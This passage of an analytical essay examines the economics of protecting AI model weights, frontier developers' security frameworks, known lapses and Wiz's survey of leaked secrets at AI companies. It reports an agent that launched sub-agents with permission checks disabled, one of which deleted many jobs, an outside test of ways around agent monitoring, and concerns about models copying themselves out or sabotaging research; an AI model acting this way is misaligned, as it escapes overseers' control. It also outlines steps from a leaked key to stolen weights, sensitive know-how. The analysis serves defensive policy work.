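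Partners' weak security reduces the amount an organisation should spend on its own, and the reduction can be much larger when there are many partners. Kunreuther and Heal point out that one infected machine in a computer network can infect all the others. If the airline figures are applied to a network of ten machines, an owner who would pay up to 200 for protection if the other nine were safe should pay only about 77 if all nine are unprotected. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the amount worth paying approaches zero. Few AI organisations are as closely connected as the machines in this example.

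The same reasoning can work in reverse, since each firm that improves its security makes security a better investment for its partners. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) drops the assumption that firms are alike and works out when a change by some of them leads the rest to follow. A large developer or cloud company would be the natural place to start, because so many others connect to it.

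### How much depends on the assumptions

The worked example treats any breach of the contractor as a theft of the weights, which is its least realistic assumption because contractors usually hold no copy. If only one contractor breach in ten led to theft of the weights, the joint risk would start at 6.4 percent instead of 23.6 percent. Raising the developer to the higher standard would cut it to 3.4 percent, while improving the contractor would cut it to 4.9 percent. Improving the developer would therefore reduce the risk more in total, but spending on the contractor would still reduce it slightly more per dollar. If fewer than about five contractor breaches in a hundred led to theft of the weights, the developer would do better to spend its next dollar on its own security.

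Whether contractors' weak security undermines a developer's strong security depends largely on a number that nobody has published for any AI company. The developer can lower that number by removing unnecessary accounts, which may cost far less than $34.7 million.

Real risks are also correlated. Both firms may run the same faulty software, so one flaw lets an attacker into both. In the extreme case, every attack that succeeds against the developer also succeeds against the contractor, and the original joint risk is 20 percent rather than 23.6 percent. Extra spending by the developer then does not reduce this risk until the contractor improves. Correlation therefore lowers the total risk somewhat but strengthens the case for improving security at the weaker firm.

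### Attackers who choose their targets

Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed, but actual attackers respond to defences. Kunreuther and Heal note that a burglar alarm with a sign outside sends the burglar to another house, whereas a hidden tracking device in a car discourages thieves from stealing any car, because they don't know which ones have it. Kunreuther and Heal cite Ayres and Levitt's study of the LoJack tracker, which found that one more device in a high-crime area brought society benefits of up to 15 times its cost, while the owner who paid for it received less than a tenth of those benefits.

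When a developer publicises a hardened data centre, attackers who still want its models may look harder at its hosts, recipients and suppliers. The developer's spending would then shift some of the risk to these partners instead of removing it. Hidden monitoring that catches intruders wherever they enter would protect the partners too, but the developer would get little credit for it.

Defenders can sometimes make an attack not worth trying anywhere. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests first and an attacker who sees the result before deciding how much effort to make. Across 25,921 combinations of costs, deterring the attacker completely was the best policy whenever either discovery or repair was cheap enough for the defender. At intermediate costs, the defender spent money on both but the attack remained profitable, and in one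 such case the attacker succeeded a third of the time. A large developer with its own engineers is more likely to have costs low enough to make complete deterrence the best policy.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds, less reassuringly, that better protection can provoke a stronger attack. In its model, both sides invest in AI, and the attacker's AI works partly by wearing down the defender's. The attacker therefore gains more from investing when there is more defence to wear down. It is unclear which of the two models better fits weight theft, and the answer may differ between a criminal looking for easy money and a state that wants a particular AI model's weights.

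An attacker's choice also depends on what the weights are worth to it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee doubts that a thief could earn much by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer would have more hardware and lower costs. He thinks an unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be worth far more, especially to a country that is behind. If he is right, serious attackers should concentrate on the few places that hold such models and leave most small developers alone.

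The cost of running a model also affects how much its weights are worth to a thief. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which training costs stop rising while the computing needed to use a model grows a hundredfold. A thief would save only the cost of training that model, which falls about fourfold each year, and would still have to pay to run it. Weights would then be less valuable to steal, though their value would fall less for a state that already owns large data centres.

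Firms also spend less when they think an attack is less likely. If the developer in the example thought the chance of an attack was only one in ten, its best spending would fall from $34.7 million to about $4.1 million. Firms can only guess this probability. A small company that believes nobody is interested in it will underspend badly if an attacker wants to use it to reach its largest customer.

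### Firms that cannot pay for the damage

One remedy is to make careless firms pay for the losses they cause. In the airline model, an airline that had to compensate the other airline would screen its bags whenever screening cost less than the total expected damage to both.

A small firm can't pay more than it is worth. If the contractor is worth $50 million and a court holds it liable for the developer's full $1 billion loss, it will go bankrupt after losing $50 million, so its most profitable choice is still to spend nothing on security. The same limit applies to a start-up that trains a model capable of serious harm, so a small developer may underspend even when it keeps the only copy.

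Identifying the source of a breach is also difficult. Kunreuther and Heal mention that investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the bag that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. Copies of a weight file are identical unless someone marked them in advance, so it may be impossible to prove whose copy leaked. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that a single insurer covering all the firms would have a reason to demand protection from each of them. Legal duties and contract terms can also change how much a small firm decides to spend on security.

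### Fixed costs and scarce staff

Firms differ in what they stand to lose, and also in the share of revenue they would need to spend on the same protection. RAND's fourth security level calls for a security team of about 100 people, which costs about the same whether the company earns $50 million a year or $50 billion.

Fixed costs can lead one firm to buy substantial protection and a moderately smaller one to buy none. A mid-sized firm in the earlier example would lose $200 million in a breach. With no fixed costs, it would spend $10 million on security, halve its breach risk to 10 percent and come out $10 million ahead. If it first had to pay $15 million for a basic security team, it would be better off spending nothing. The large developer would gain about $121 million from its security before paying the same $15 million, so the fixed cost would hardly affect its decision.

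Skilled security staff are hard to find at any salary. Ladish recalls that Anthropic's security team had two part-time staff in 2022. By early 2024 it had a few dozen people and expected to double. He thought that most of the best defensive engineers worked at large technology companies, which makes them hard for small firms and governments to hire. In the example, if a small firm's less experienced staff achieve half as much with each dollar, the loss that would justify extra spending doubles from $50 million to $100 million.

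Small firms can avoid some of these costs by renting from a large cloud company that spreads the cost of its security team over thousands of customers. The cloud company protects the building and the machines, but the customer remains responsible for its passwords. A small firm with a simple system may also have less to defend. Larger organisations tend to have stronger security, but not always.

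### Racing and the theft of models

Competition discourages security spending by large and small developers alike. Security slows researchers down, for instance when they can reach the weights only through a narrow interface, and the delay does more harm when a rival is close behind. If each dollar of security costs the developer in the example another dollar in lost time, its best spending drops from $34.7 million to $21.6 million, and its breach risk rises from 4.5 to 6.3 percent. Ladish thought that existing incentives might take companies to RAND's third security level, and a few to the fourth, but not to the fifth. He roughly guessed, and nobody has tested, that the fifth would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid for it at a disadvantage.

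Formal models of AI races show a similar pattern for safety in general. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises, each firm chooses how much care to take, and taking less improves its chance of winning. When one firm cuts safety, the others follow. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives thresholds for a two-player version in which each player must either always play safe or always play unsafe. If the maximum chance of disaster is below about 52 percent, both play unsafe. Between 52 and 92 percent, either both play safe or both play unsafe, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 92 percent, the only stable result is that both play safe. These thresholds depend on the chosen payoffs and aren't estimates for real companies. Developers may also neglect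 weight security less than other kinds of safety, because it protects their own lead as well as the public.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) found that the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across a set of simulation games. This shows what informed players expect, though they may have expected it partly because they had read the same reports. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses, a foreign power also obtains the weights of an advanced model, which sets off a sprint to copy the model and make it larger.

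The mathematical models mostly describe a leader and a follower. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower begins six months behind and catches up through its own research and the diffusion of the leader's advances. Theft would be a very fast form of diffusion. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state that is behind would use a risky technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. In either case, a theft that closed the gap could trigger the dangerous use.

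The risk of theft also affects how much a developer gains by winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is less attractive because a stolen model can wipe out a lead. A short forum post, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, concludes that better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse. If a thief copies the winner's model with probability s, and a copy puts both sides level, the expected difference between winning and losing shrinks to 1 − s of its original size. Reducing the chance of theft from 80 to 20 percent would make that difference four times as large. Jordan, in *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, writes that nobody would invest in a model for profit if anyone could steal it, but that the incentive to race would be enormous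 if theft were impossible.

The post presents this as a possible side effect, not as a reason to leave weights exposed. The effect is uncertain, since a leader that feels safe from theft may feel able to slow down. Poor security also doesn't stop a race among rivals who each believe their own weights are safe.

Several writers on international relations treat imperfect security as useful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments which can easily spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects will deter any of them from seeking a monopoly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this requires security strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere. That would put developers at about RAND's third security level. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the same situation as a dilemma for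 a country that tries to build a decisive AI system. Its rivals keep pace if their spies can get in, and may attack if they can't.

These arguments concern whole countries and don't explain why a data contractor leaves a password exposed. Most treat each side as a single player, so they can't account for differences between a developer and its suppliers. They also require an unlikely degree of control over who gets in, because a weakness that one intelligence agency can exploit may let in others, and the methods used to exploit it can spread to criminals.

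### Predictions that evidence could refute

If each firm considers only its own losses, small firms should protect dangerous models less well than large firms protect similar ones. Fixed costs should also split firms into two groups, one doing very little to protect its models and the other a great deal. If security instead rises smoothly with firm size, that would suggest fixed costs matter less than the example implies. Finding no relation between security and size would count against both explanations.

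If externalities explain unequal spending on security, contractors' security should depend more on what their customers demand and check than on how much damage an intruder could do through them. A fair test would compare contractors of similar size and access, with and without demanding customers. If their security were the same, ignorance or a shortage of skilled staff would be a better explanation than externalities.

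If attackers switch to easier targets, a growing share of serious intrusions will begin at leading developers' suppliers, hosts and customers as the developers improve their own defences. If that share stayed flat through several years of improvement, it would suggest that attackers switch targets less readily than burglars do. Changes in what companies report could easily hide this trend or create a false one, so testing for it requires investigators' records as well as public announcements.

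If racing weakens security, postponed security work and exceptions to developers' own rules should be most common when a rival is about to release a comparable model. If developers repeatedly delayed their own releases to finish security work while a rival was close behind, the effect of racing would be weaker than in these models.

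## What the largest developers promise and what can be checked

Outsiders can't inspect how a frontier developer stores its weights, so most of what they know comes from the developer's own documents. The main ones are frontier safety frameworks, in which companies explain how they will handle models with dangerous abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

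In these frameworks, companies usually promise to protect a model's weights to a certain standard if tests show that the model has a certain dangerous ability. Such a promise is hard to check unless the company also names the attackers it expects to stop. For example, a theft by a criminal gang would show that a company had broken a promise to keep such gangs out, but nobody can show that it has broken a promise of "strong security".

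### Which attackers each company plans for

The table compares seven large developers. Anthropic's entry is based on its July 2026 policy and August 2026 risk report, and the other entries are based on frameworks from 2025. Some details may have changed because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since updated their frameworks, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit.

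| Company | Attackers the weights should withstand | What sets off the duty | Left out or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | A model could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Sophisticated insiders; states using new attack methods |
| OpenAI | None named | "High" ability in a tracked area, such as cyberattacks | The security standard for "Critical" models |
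| Google DeepMind | RAND's OC2, OC3 or OC4, depending on the ability | A "critical capability level", such as automating most AI research | OC5; all measures are recommendations |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | High risk in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy | Full requirements for "critical" models |
| Amazon | No grade of attacker named | Critical ability in weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | Which attackers count |
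| Meta | Hackers in general | High or critical risk in cyberattacks or weapons | For critical models, anything not technically feasible or commercially practicable |
| xAI | A motivated attacker without state backing | None; the promise is general | States |

No company in the table promises to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). Google DeepMind comes closest, since it recommends security at about RAND's SL4 for a model that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. But it describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and it might not adopt them if other companies don't.

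OpenAI reserved a similar right in 2025. If a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own, as long as it said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. Like Kunreuther and Heal's two airlines, developers that make their security depend on one another's could get stuck in a position where none of them invests, without any of them breaking a promise.

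Microsoft promised more protection against insiders than Anthropic did, because it includes them among the attackers it will stop once a model reaches high risk. Meta's promise to protect its most dangerous models was the least definite, because it depends on what Meta itself judges commercially practicable.

Outside checks are limited. OpenAI promised to publish summaries of findings from internal and independent security audits. Microsoft relies on internal audit and board oversight. The Future of Life Institute urges Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to create a way to audit its framework. Anthropic pays for an outside review about once a year, which checks whether it followed its own procedures but not how well they work. None of the seven companies appears to have published the results of an outside team's attempt to steal its weights.

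The Institute found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, and it urges the French company Mistral to publish a full one. All four release the weights of many of their models but still have to protect the unreleased ones, and without a framework outsiders can't tell which attackers they plan for. A company can guard its files well without publishing anything about it, so a missing framework doesn't prove that security is weak.

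### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has published unusually detailed promises about its weights, which makes them easier to criticise. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. They are separate from RAND's similarly numbered security levels. One part of ASL-3 makes the model harder to misuse, and another protects the weights.

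The version log for Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 security controls, which the company called non-binding. Access to the weights would be temporary and require approval from more than one person. Researchers would get tools that let them work without directly accessing the weights. Anthropic would also plant decoys, including fake weight files, to catch intruders, and have specialists search its offices for listening devices.

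Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections took effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents this as preparation for models that might soon need them, and says the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. From May 14, 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone whom a state had compromised. It no longer covered theft by a skilled engineer acting alone or by an ordinary employee whom a foreign government was blackmailing.

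Anthropic explains why it thought this acceptable in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat it had in mind requires many people to have a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to come about through a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also thought the few employees who could steal the weights added little to the risk. For models that automate AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

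The argument about jailbreaks doesn't account for how far one theft can spread. If an employee posts the weights online, anyone can copy them and the developer can't undo the leak, whereas it can often block a jailbreak once it knows about it. The argument about numbers covers only employees who might steal the weights, not outsiders who could take over an employee's account. The exclusion covered people who could request access to systems that process the weights, which could be a large part of an AI developer's technical staff.

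Anthropic may not have removed any protection when it changed the standard's wording. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for someone acting alone, whatever the standard covers. But the company narrowed the standard in the same month it had to start meeting it, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic found the old version unnecessary or couldn't comply with it.

Anthropic still excluded insiders when it published its second risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, summarises the report's appendix on weight security, which also excludes state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. Its claim about competitors can only be an informed opinion, since it has direct knowledge only of its own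 systems.

The appendix lists ten controls:

- limits on how fast data can leave the network
- approval by two people for access to weights
- a list of approved programs, with all others blocked
- hardware security keys
- approval of each device
- restrictions on where cloud storage may be
- hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts
- separation of networks
- central monitoring for unusual activity
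- rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved locations

Anthropic has caveats about six of the ten controls, but it redacted them and didn't identify the six. It has a good reason to hide weak points from attackers. But as a result, readers know that most of the controls have some limitation and can't judge whether those limitations matter.

Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect. Its models run on more and more machines from providers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities may grow faster than its defences. It expects its measures against distillation and anonymous use to make theft more attractive, because they close off easier ways to obtain its models' capabilities.

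### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Earlier versions listed required controls for each safety level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and the two differ considerably on weight security.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
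|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to make new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security at about RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research; records of all critical AI development | Security at about SL4; controls on insiders, including the chief executive |

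Anthropic thinks safety would probably require SL4 for the two more dangerous kinds of model, but it doesn't promise to reach SL4 by itself. It calls this a collective action problem because, if one developer stopped to put strong protections in place and the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its influence.

That reasoning applies better to pausing development than to protecting weights. If several companies have equally dangerous models, one company's strong security achieves less, because a thief can steal from another. But a company with a clear lead holds the weights a thief would most want, and guarding them can reduce the danger whatever its rivals do. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that meets its threshold for automated AI research,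 has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's old policy, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same abilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic now describes the old policy as a commitment to protect its models whatever other companies did. That description overstates how firm the old policy was and how much it changed in 2026.

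Critics still regard the rewrite as a serious retreat. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that it leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself. Anthropic replies that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. It has a point, since a list from 2023 might require an outdated control and miss a better one. But an outsider can see whether something is missing much more easily with a list than with an argument.

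The new policy adds some disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can complain if the public version misleads. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for one. So outsiders might not see the six hidden caveats until Anthropic has a model for which it already recommends SL4.

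Anthropic sets out its plans for better security in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and says the goals in it are not hard commitments. One goal is to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. Anthropic also thinks its models might automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027. If both dates hold, models that can do this could arrive several months before the improvements are finished.

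The roadmap also describes research into extreme security, such as working on isolated networks. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first stage from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on ordinary improvements first. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was using them to measure how much isolation slows researchers down. It had not added matching physical security, but it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This supports RAND's judgement that the highest level was out of reach in 2024, and suggests that lost productivity is part of the obstacle.

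### What the comparative scores measure

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 percent.

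The study includes weight security under "containment measures", which it defines as information security controls that prevent people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself out. Ideally, a company would specify these controls in advance, tie them to particular dangerous abilities and keep checking that they work. Containment is part of a wider category, risk treatment, in which the median score was 21 percent and the best combination of practices again scored 54 percent. That category also covers safeguards against misuse, so its scores don't rank the companies by how well they protect weights.

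Stelling and colleagues warn that they assessed whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company that protects its weights very well could still score 10 percent if it wrote little down. The study came out in December 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that scored 34 percent.

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, which may be the assessment's most useful finding for weight security. Without such a limit, nobody can say whether SL3 is good enough for a particular model. A company that would accept a 10 percent chance of theft each year needs quite different defences from one that would accept 0.1 percent.

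The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies in July 2026. The experts used evidence collected up to June 3, including public documents, test results and an optional company survey. Each expert gave grades in six areas and decided how to weight the 37 indicators.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
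| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

None of the index's 37 indicators is about weight security. The closest two cover how frameworks treat risk and rewards for people who report flaws in a company's systems. The grades, including xAI's F and Anthropic's C+, are therefore not evidence of how well each company protects its weights. The index doesn't include Microsoft or Amazon.

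The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may improve a grade by showing the experts practices that are not public. Either way, the index partly measures openness. The index is better evidence of how promises have changed. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a dangerous limit.

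The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that security varies across the industry. That is very likely true, but the published scores can't show how much it varies, because they mostly compare documents.

### Who says that leading developers are at SL2 or SL3

People often describe the leading developers as being at SL2 or SL3. One source is Ladish's February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His "informed guess" was that most AI labs were between the two levels, and he thought the labs might differ quite a bit. He had spoken to people who worked on RAND's report, but he had left Anthropic in 2022 and was speaking as an outsider.

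A more recent essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, meaning they can stop organised criminals and insiders. It cites RAND's definition of the level but no outside test. It also describes several lapses at Anthropic as evidence of a low baseline of security, which is hard to reconcile with an SL3 rating.

Security probably improved between 2024 and 2026, given how much the companies' security teams grew. The two estimates may also suggest an improvement, but they are two people's opinions rather than measurements.

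Published controls also don't show which RAND security level a company has reached. The essay notes that Anthropic's blocking of unapproved programs is one of RAND's SL4 measures. Its limits on outgoing data are close to another, but Anthropic enforces them through the network, while RAND calls for hardware enforcement. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company could have several SL4 measures and still be at SL2. Anthropic could also meet its own ASL-3 standard in full without reaching SL3, because SL3 is meant to stop insiders and ASL-3 excludes sophisticated ones.

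Early in 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents inside the company. This is the closest thing to an outside test of weight security, though it didn't test whether a person could steal the weights. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some. The exercise shows that a developer can let an outsider attack its defences and then report the outcome.

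Testing that properly would be expensive. Suppose an assessor hires teams with an OC3 attacker's resources and wants to be 95 percent confident that each attempt has less than a 20 percent chance of success, the upper limit of RAND's lowest score. If the attempts are independent, the assessor would need about 14 failures in a row, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 4 percent. At up to $1 million per attempt, the tests could cost $14 million, and the company's systems would keep changing in the meantime. A single success, however, would cast serious doubt on the company's claim.

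Some simpler checks would still help. A developer could let an auditor confirm how many people can copy its weights and how many places it stores each model, then publish both numbers without giving an attacker much help. RAND would limit the number of people who can copy the weights to 20 at SL3.

### Unreleased models

A developer's most dangerous models are often ones the public never uses. Researchers may keep a version without safeguards, or train one to behave badly in order to study it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should protect these models first, with defences strong enough to withstand state-backed attackers at OC4. This would cost less than raising security everywhere and let a company try out stricter rules on a small scale.

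It also points to a gap in the frameworks. If security depends on test results, a model that nobody tests will never trigger the stricter protection. A company might test its public model thoroughly but leave a more dangerous variant untested because it never intends to release that one.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff heavily use an internal model called Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. Anthropic describes it as noticeably better than its released models at many internal tasks.

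OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached, or seems likely to reach, "Critical" ability, even if OpenAI never releases it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber abilities, and Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release for this reason. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

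OpenAI, a leading company, accepted a delay while its rivals were close behind, which simple models of a race would not predict. The delay doesn't show how well OpenAI protects Astra's weights. OpenAI's 2025 framework left the security standard for Critical models to be defined later, so nobody could use it to work out what protection Astra should have.

### More staff for security

Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. That is more people than the whole security team RAND recommends at SL4. But the figure includes reliability and privacy staff, and many of the engineers may never work on protecting weights. Reassigned engineers also need time to learn the work.

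Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted the same month, describes other measures. The company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a system to watch for dangerous behaviour. It also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. These measures mainly address what its models might do by themselves, but the monitoring could also expose a thief who uses an agent to search for the weights.

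All of this is evidence of effort, which is easier to see than results. A company that transfers 150 engineers may be well ahead of its competitors, or it may have found that it was far behind.

### Lapses at large developers

The known security lapses at large developers exposed documents, code and know-how, and in one case let outsiders use a model. None is known to have exposed the weights of a frontier model.

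In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally made unpublished files public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* explains that the company's web publishing system made files public by default. The exposed files included a draft announcement of the Mythos model and internal comparisons of its performance. Anthropic had to confirm that the model existed and bring forward its announcement.

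Later that month, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding application. The code runs on users' machines and sends requests to a model elsewhere, so it did not contain the model's weights. In April, outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself but did not get a copy of its weights.

These mistakes show that a company with detailed security policies can still make elementary errors, but they provide little direct evidence about the security of the weight files, which a developer should keep on entirely different systems from its web pages. Anthropic's August risk report describes a more relevant internal incident, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of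 these deleted a large number of other jobs.

Anthropic noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. Its monitoring didn't cover the agents, and it had no log of that employee's use of AI, so it can't confirm its belief that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs. There is no indication that the agents touched any weights. But a thief copying files would try not to delete anything, and Anthropic might not have noticed the copying in that part of the system. It has since added controls that would very likely prevent a repeat.

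Anthropic appears often in this account partly because it discloses so much. A company that publishes a 186-page risk report gives critics more to work with than one that publishes nothing, so comparing companies by their known incidents would be unfair to the more open one. Other large developers have had breaches too. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, though there is no report that the hacker reached the weights.

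The clearest proven theft by an insider happened at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The confidential files he took covered the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run its AI models, not the model weights. He took them while secretly working with technology companies in China.

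Ding had legitimate access as an employee of a company that spends heavily on security, and he kept taking files for about a year. According to prosecutors, he copied text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Nobody could move terabytes of weights that way, and limits on outgoing data should catch anyone who tried, but those limits would do very little to stop an engineer from copying a few pages a day.

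## What measurements show about smaller AI companies

Most smaller AI companies publish little about how they protect their weights, so there are few promises to check. Outsiders can still look for mistakes these companies have made in public. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, describes an unusually thorough search for such mistakes. Wiz is a cloud security firm that sells a scanner for finding them, so it benefits when readers worry about them.

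### How Wiz searched the Forbes AI 50

Wiz looked for leaked secrets on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A secret is a password or key that lets a person or program use a service. Programmers often paste one into their code during testing and forget to remove it before making the code public.

The study took its companies from the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. The list includes Anthropic as well as firms such as Glean, which sells workplace search software. The study therefore leaves out public companies such as Google and Microsoft, and the far more numerous start-ups that never became prominent.

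GitHub and many companies already scan public code for keys, so Wiz focused on places those scans often miss. It searched each project's full history of changes, where a key can remain after a programmer deletes it from the current version. It also searched deleted copies of projects, logs from automated jobs, and snippets of code that people post separately.

Wiz then extended the search to the personal accounts of people who worked at each company. It started with the public list of members, added likely colleagues from followers, contributors and matching accounts on other sites, and then confirmed who they were. *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, an earlier and less systematic Wiz search, found that 56 percent of the secrets that could harm a company were in employees' personal projects. The later study also covered keys for newer AI services, such as Perplexity and Groq, which common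 scanners didn't recognise.

Wiz counted only secrets it had verified, which excludes fake keys and examples from manuals. It doesn't say how it verified them, but researchers usually send the service a harmless request to see whether it accepts the key. A verified key works, but it may not give access to anything important.

Wiz found at least one verified leak at 65 percent of the companies, after leaving out "the few without a GitHub presence" from its list of 50. It didn't say how many it left out. Its summary and SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) both read as though the figure were a share of all 50, but 32 companies would be 64 percent and 33 would be 66 percent. If Wiz left out between one and four companies, the result must be 32 of 49, 31 of 48 or 30 of 46, which is 60 to 64 percent of the full list.

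### Two companies that don't fit a simple size effect

The company with the smallest GitHub presence that leaked secrets had 14 members and no public projects. The company with the largest presence that didn't leak any had 28 members and 60 public projects. Wiz thinks this second company probably manages its secrets well. It may also have been lucky, or Wiz may have missed a leak.

These cases show that a company can leak with a tiny public presence or avoid leaking with a larger one. But the second case also implies that every company with a presence larger than 60 projects and 28 members did leak. Wiz doesn't explain how it ranked companies with more projects but fewer members, so the cut-off is vague. Even so, the results suggest that leaks become more common as companies put more code and people on GitHub, which is the opposite of what we would expect if small companies were simply more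 careless.

A company's size may matter more after a leak. Almost half of Wiz's warnings did not reach the company or got no response, and many companies had no official channel for reporting leaks. LangChain and ElevenLabs, two of the better-known companies, fixed their leaks promptly. In its earlier search, Wiz had the most trouble with small start-ups that had no security team. It wrote to founders and staff by email and on social networks, but the vast majority of its first messages went unanswered.

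A leaked key stays dangerous until someone cancels it, so responding slowly is a weakness. But a company's failure to reply to a warning is only a rough measure of how slowly it responds. A founder may mistake a stranger's warning for a sales pitch, particularly if it comes from a company that sells security products, or may cancel the key without writing back.

### From a leaked key to a private model

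A thief who finds a key on GitHub still has to get through several steps to steal a model's weights:

1. The key must still work when the thief finds it.
2. It must belong to a service that stores models. Many AI keys give only model access.
3. It must have permission to read private files. A careful company limits each key to one project or task.
4. The files must include weights that are worth stealing.
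5. The thief must download them before the company notices or a limit on outgoing data stops the transfer.

The kinds of key that Wiz found differ greatly in how far they lead.

| Service the key belongs to | What the key normally opens | How close it leads to weights |
|---|---|---|
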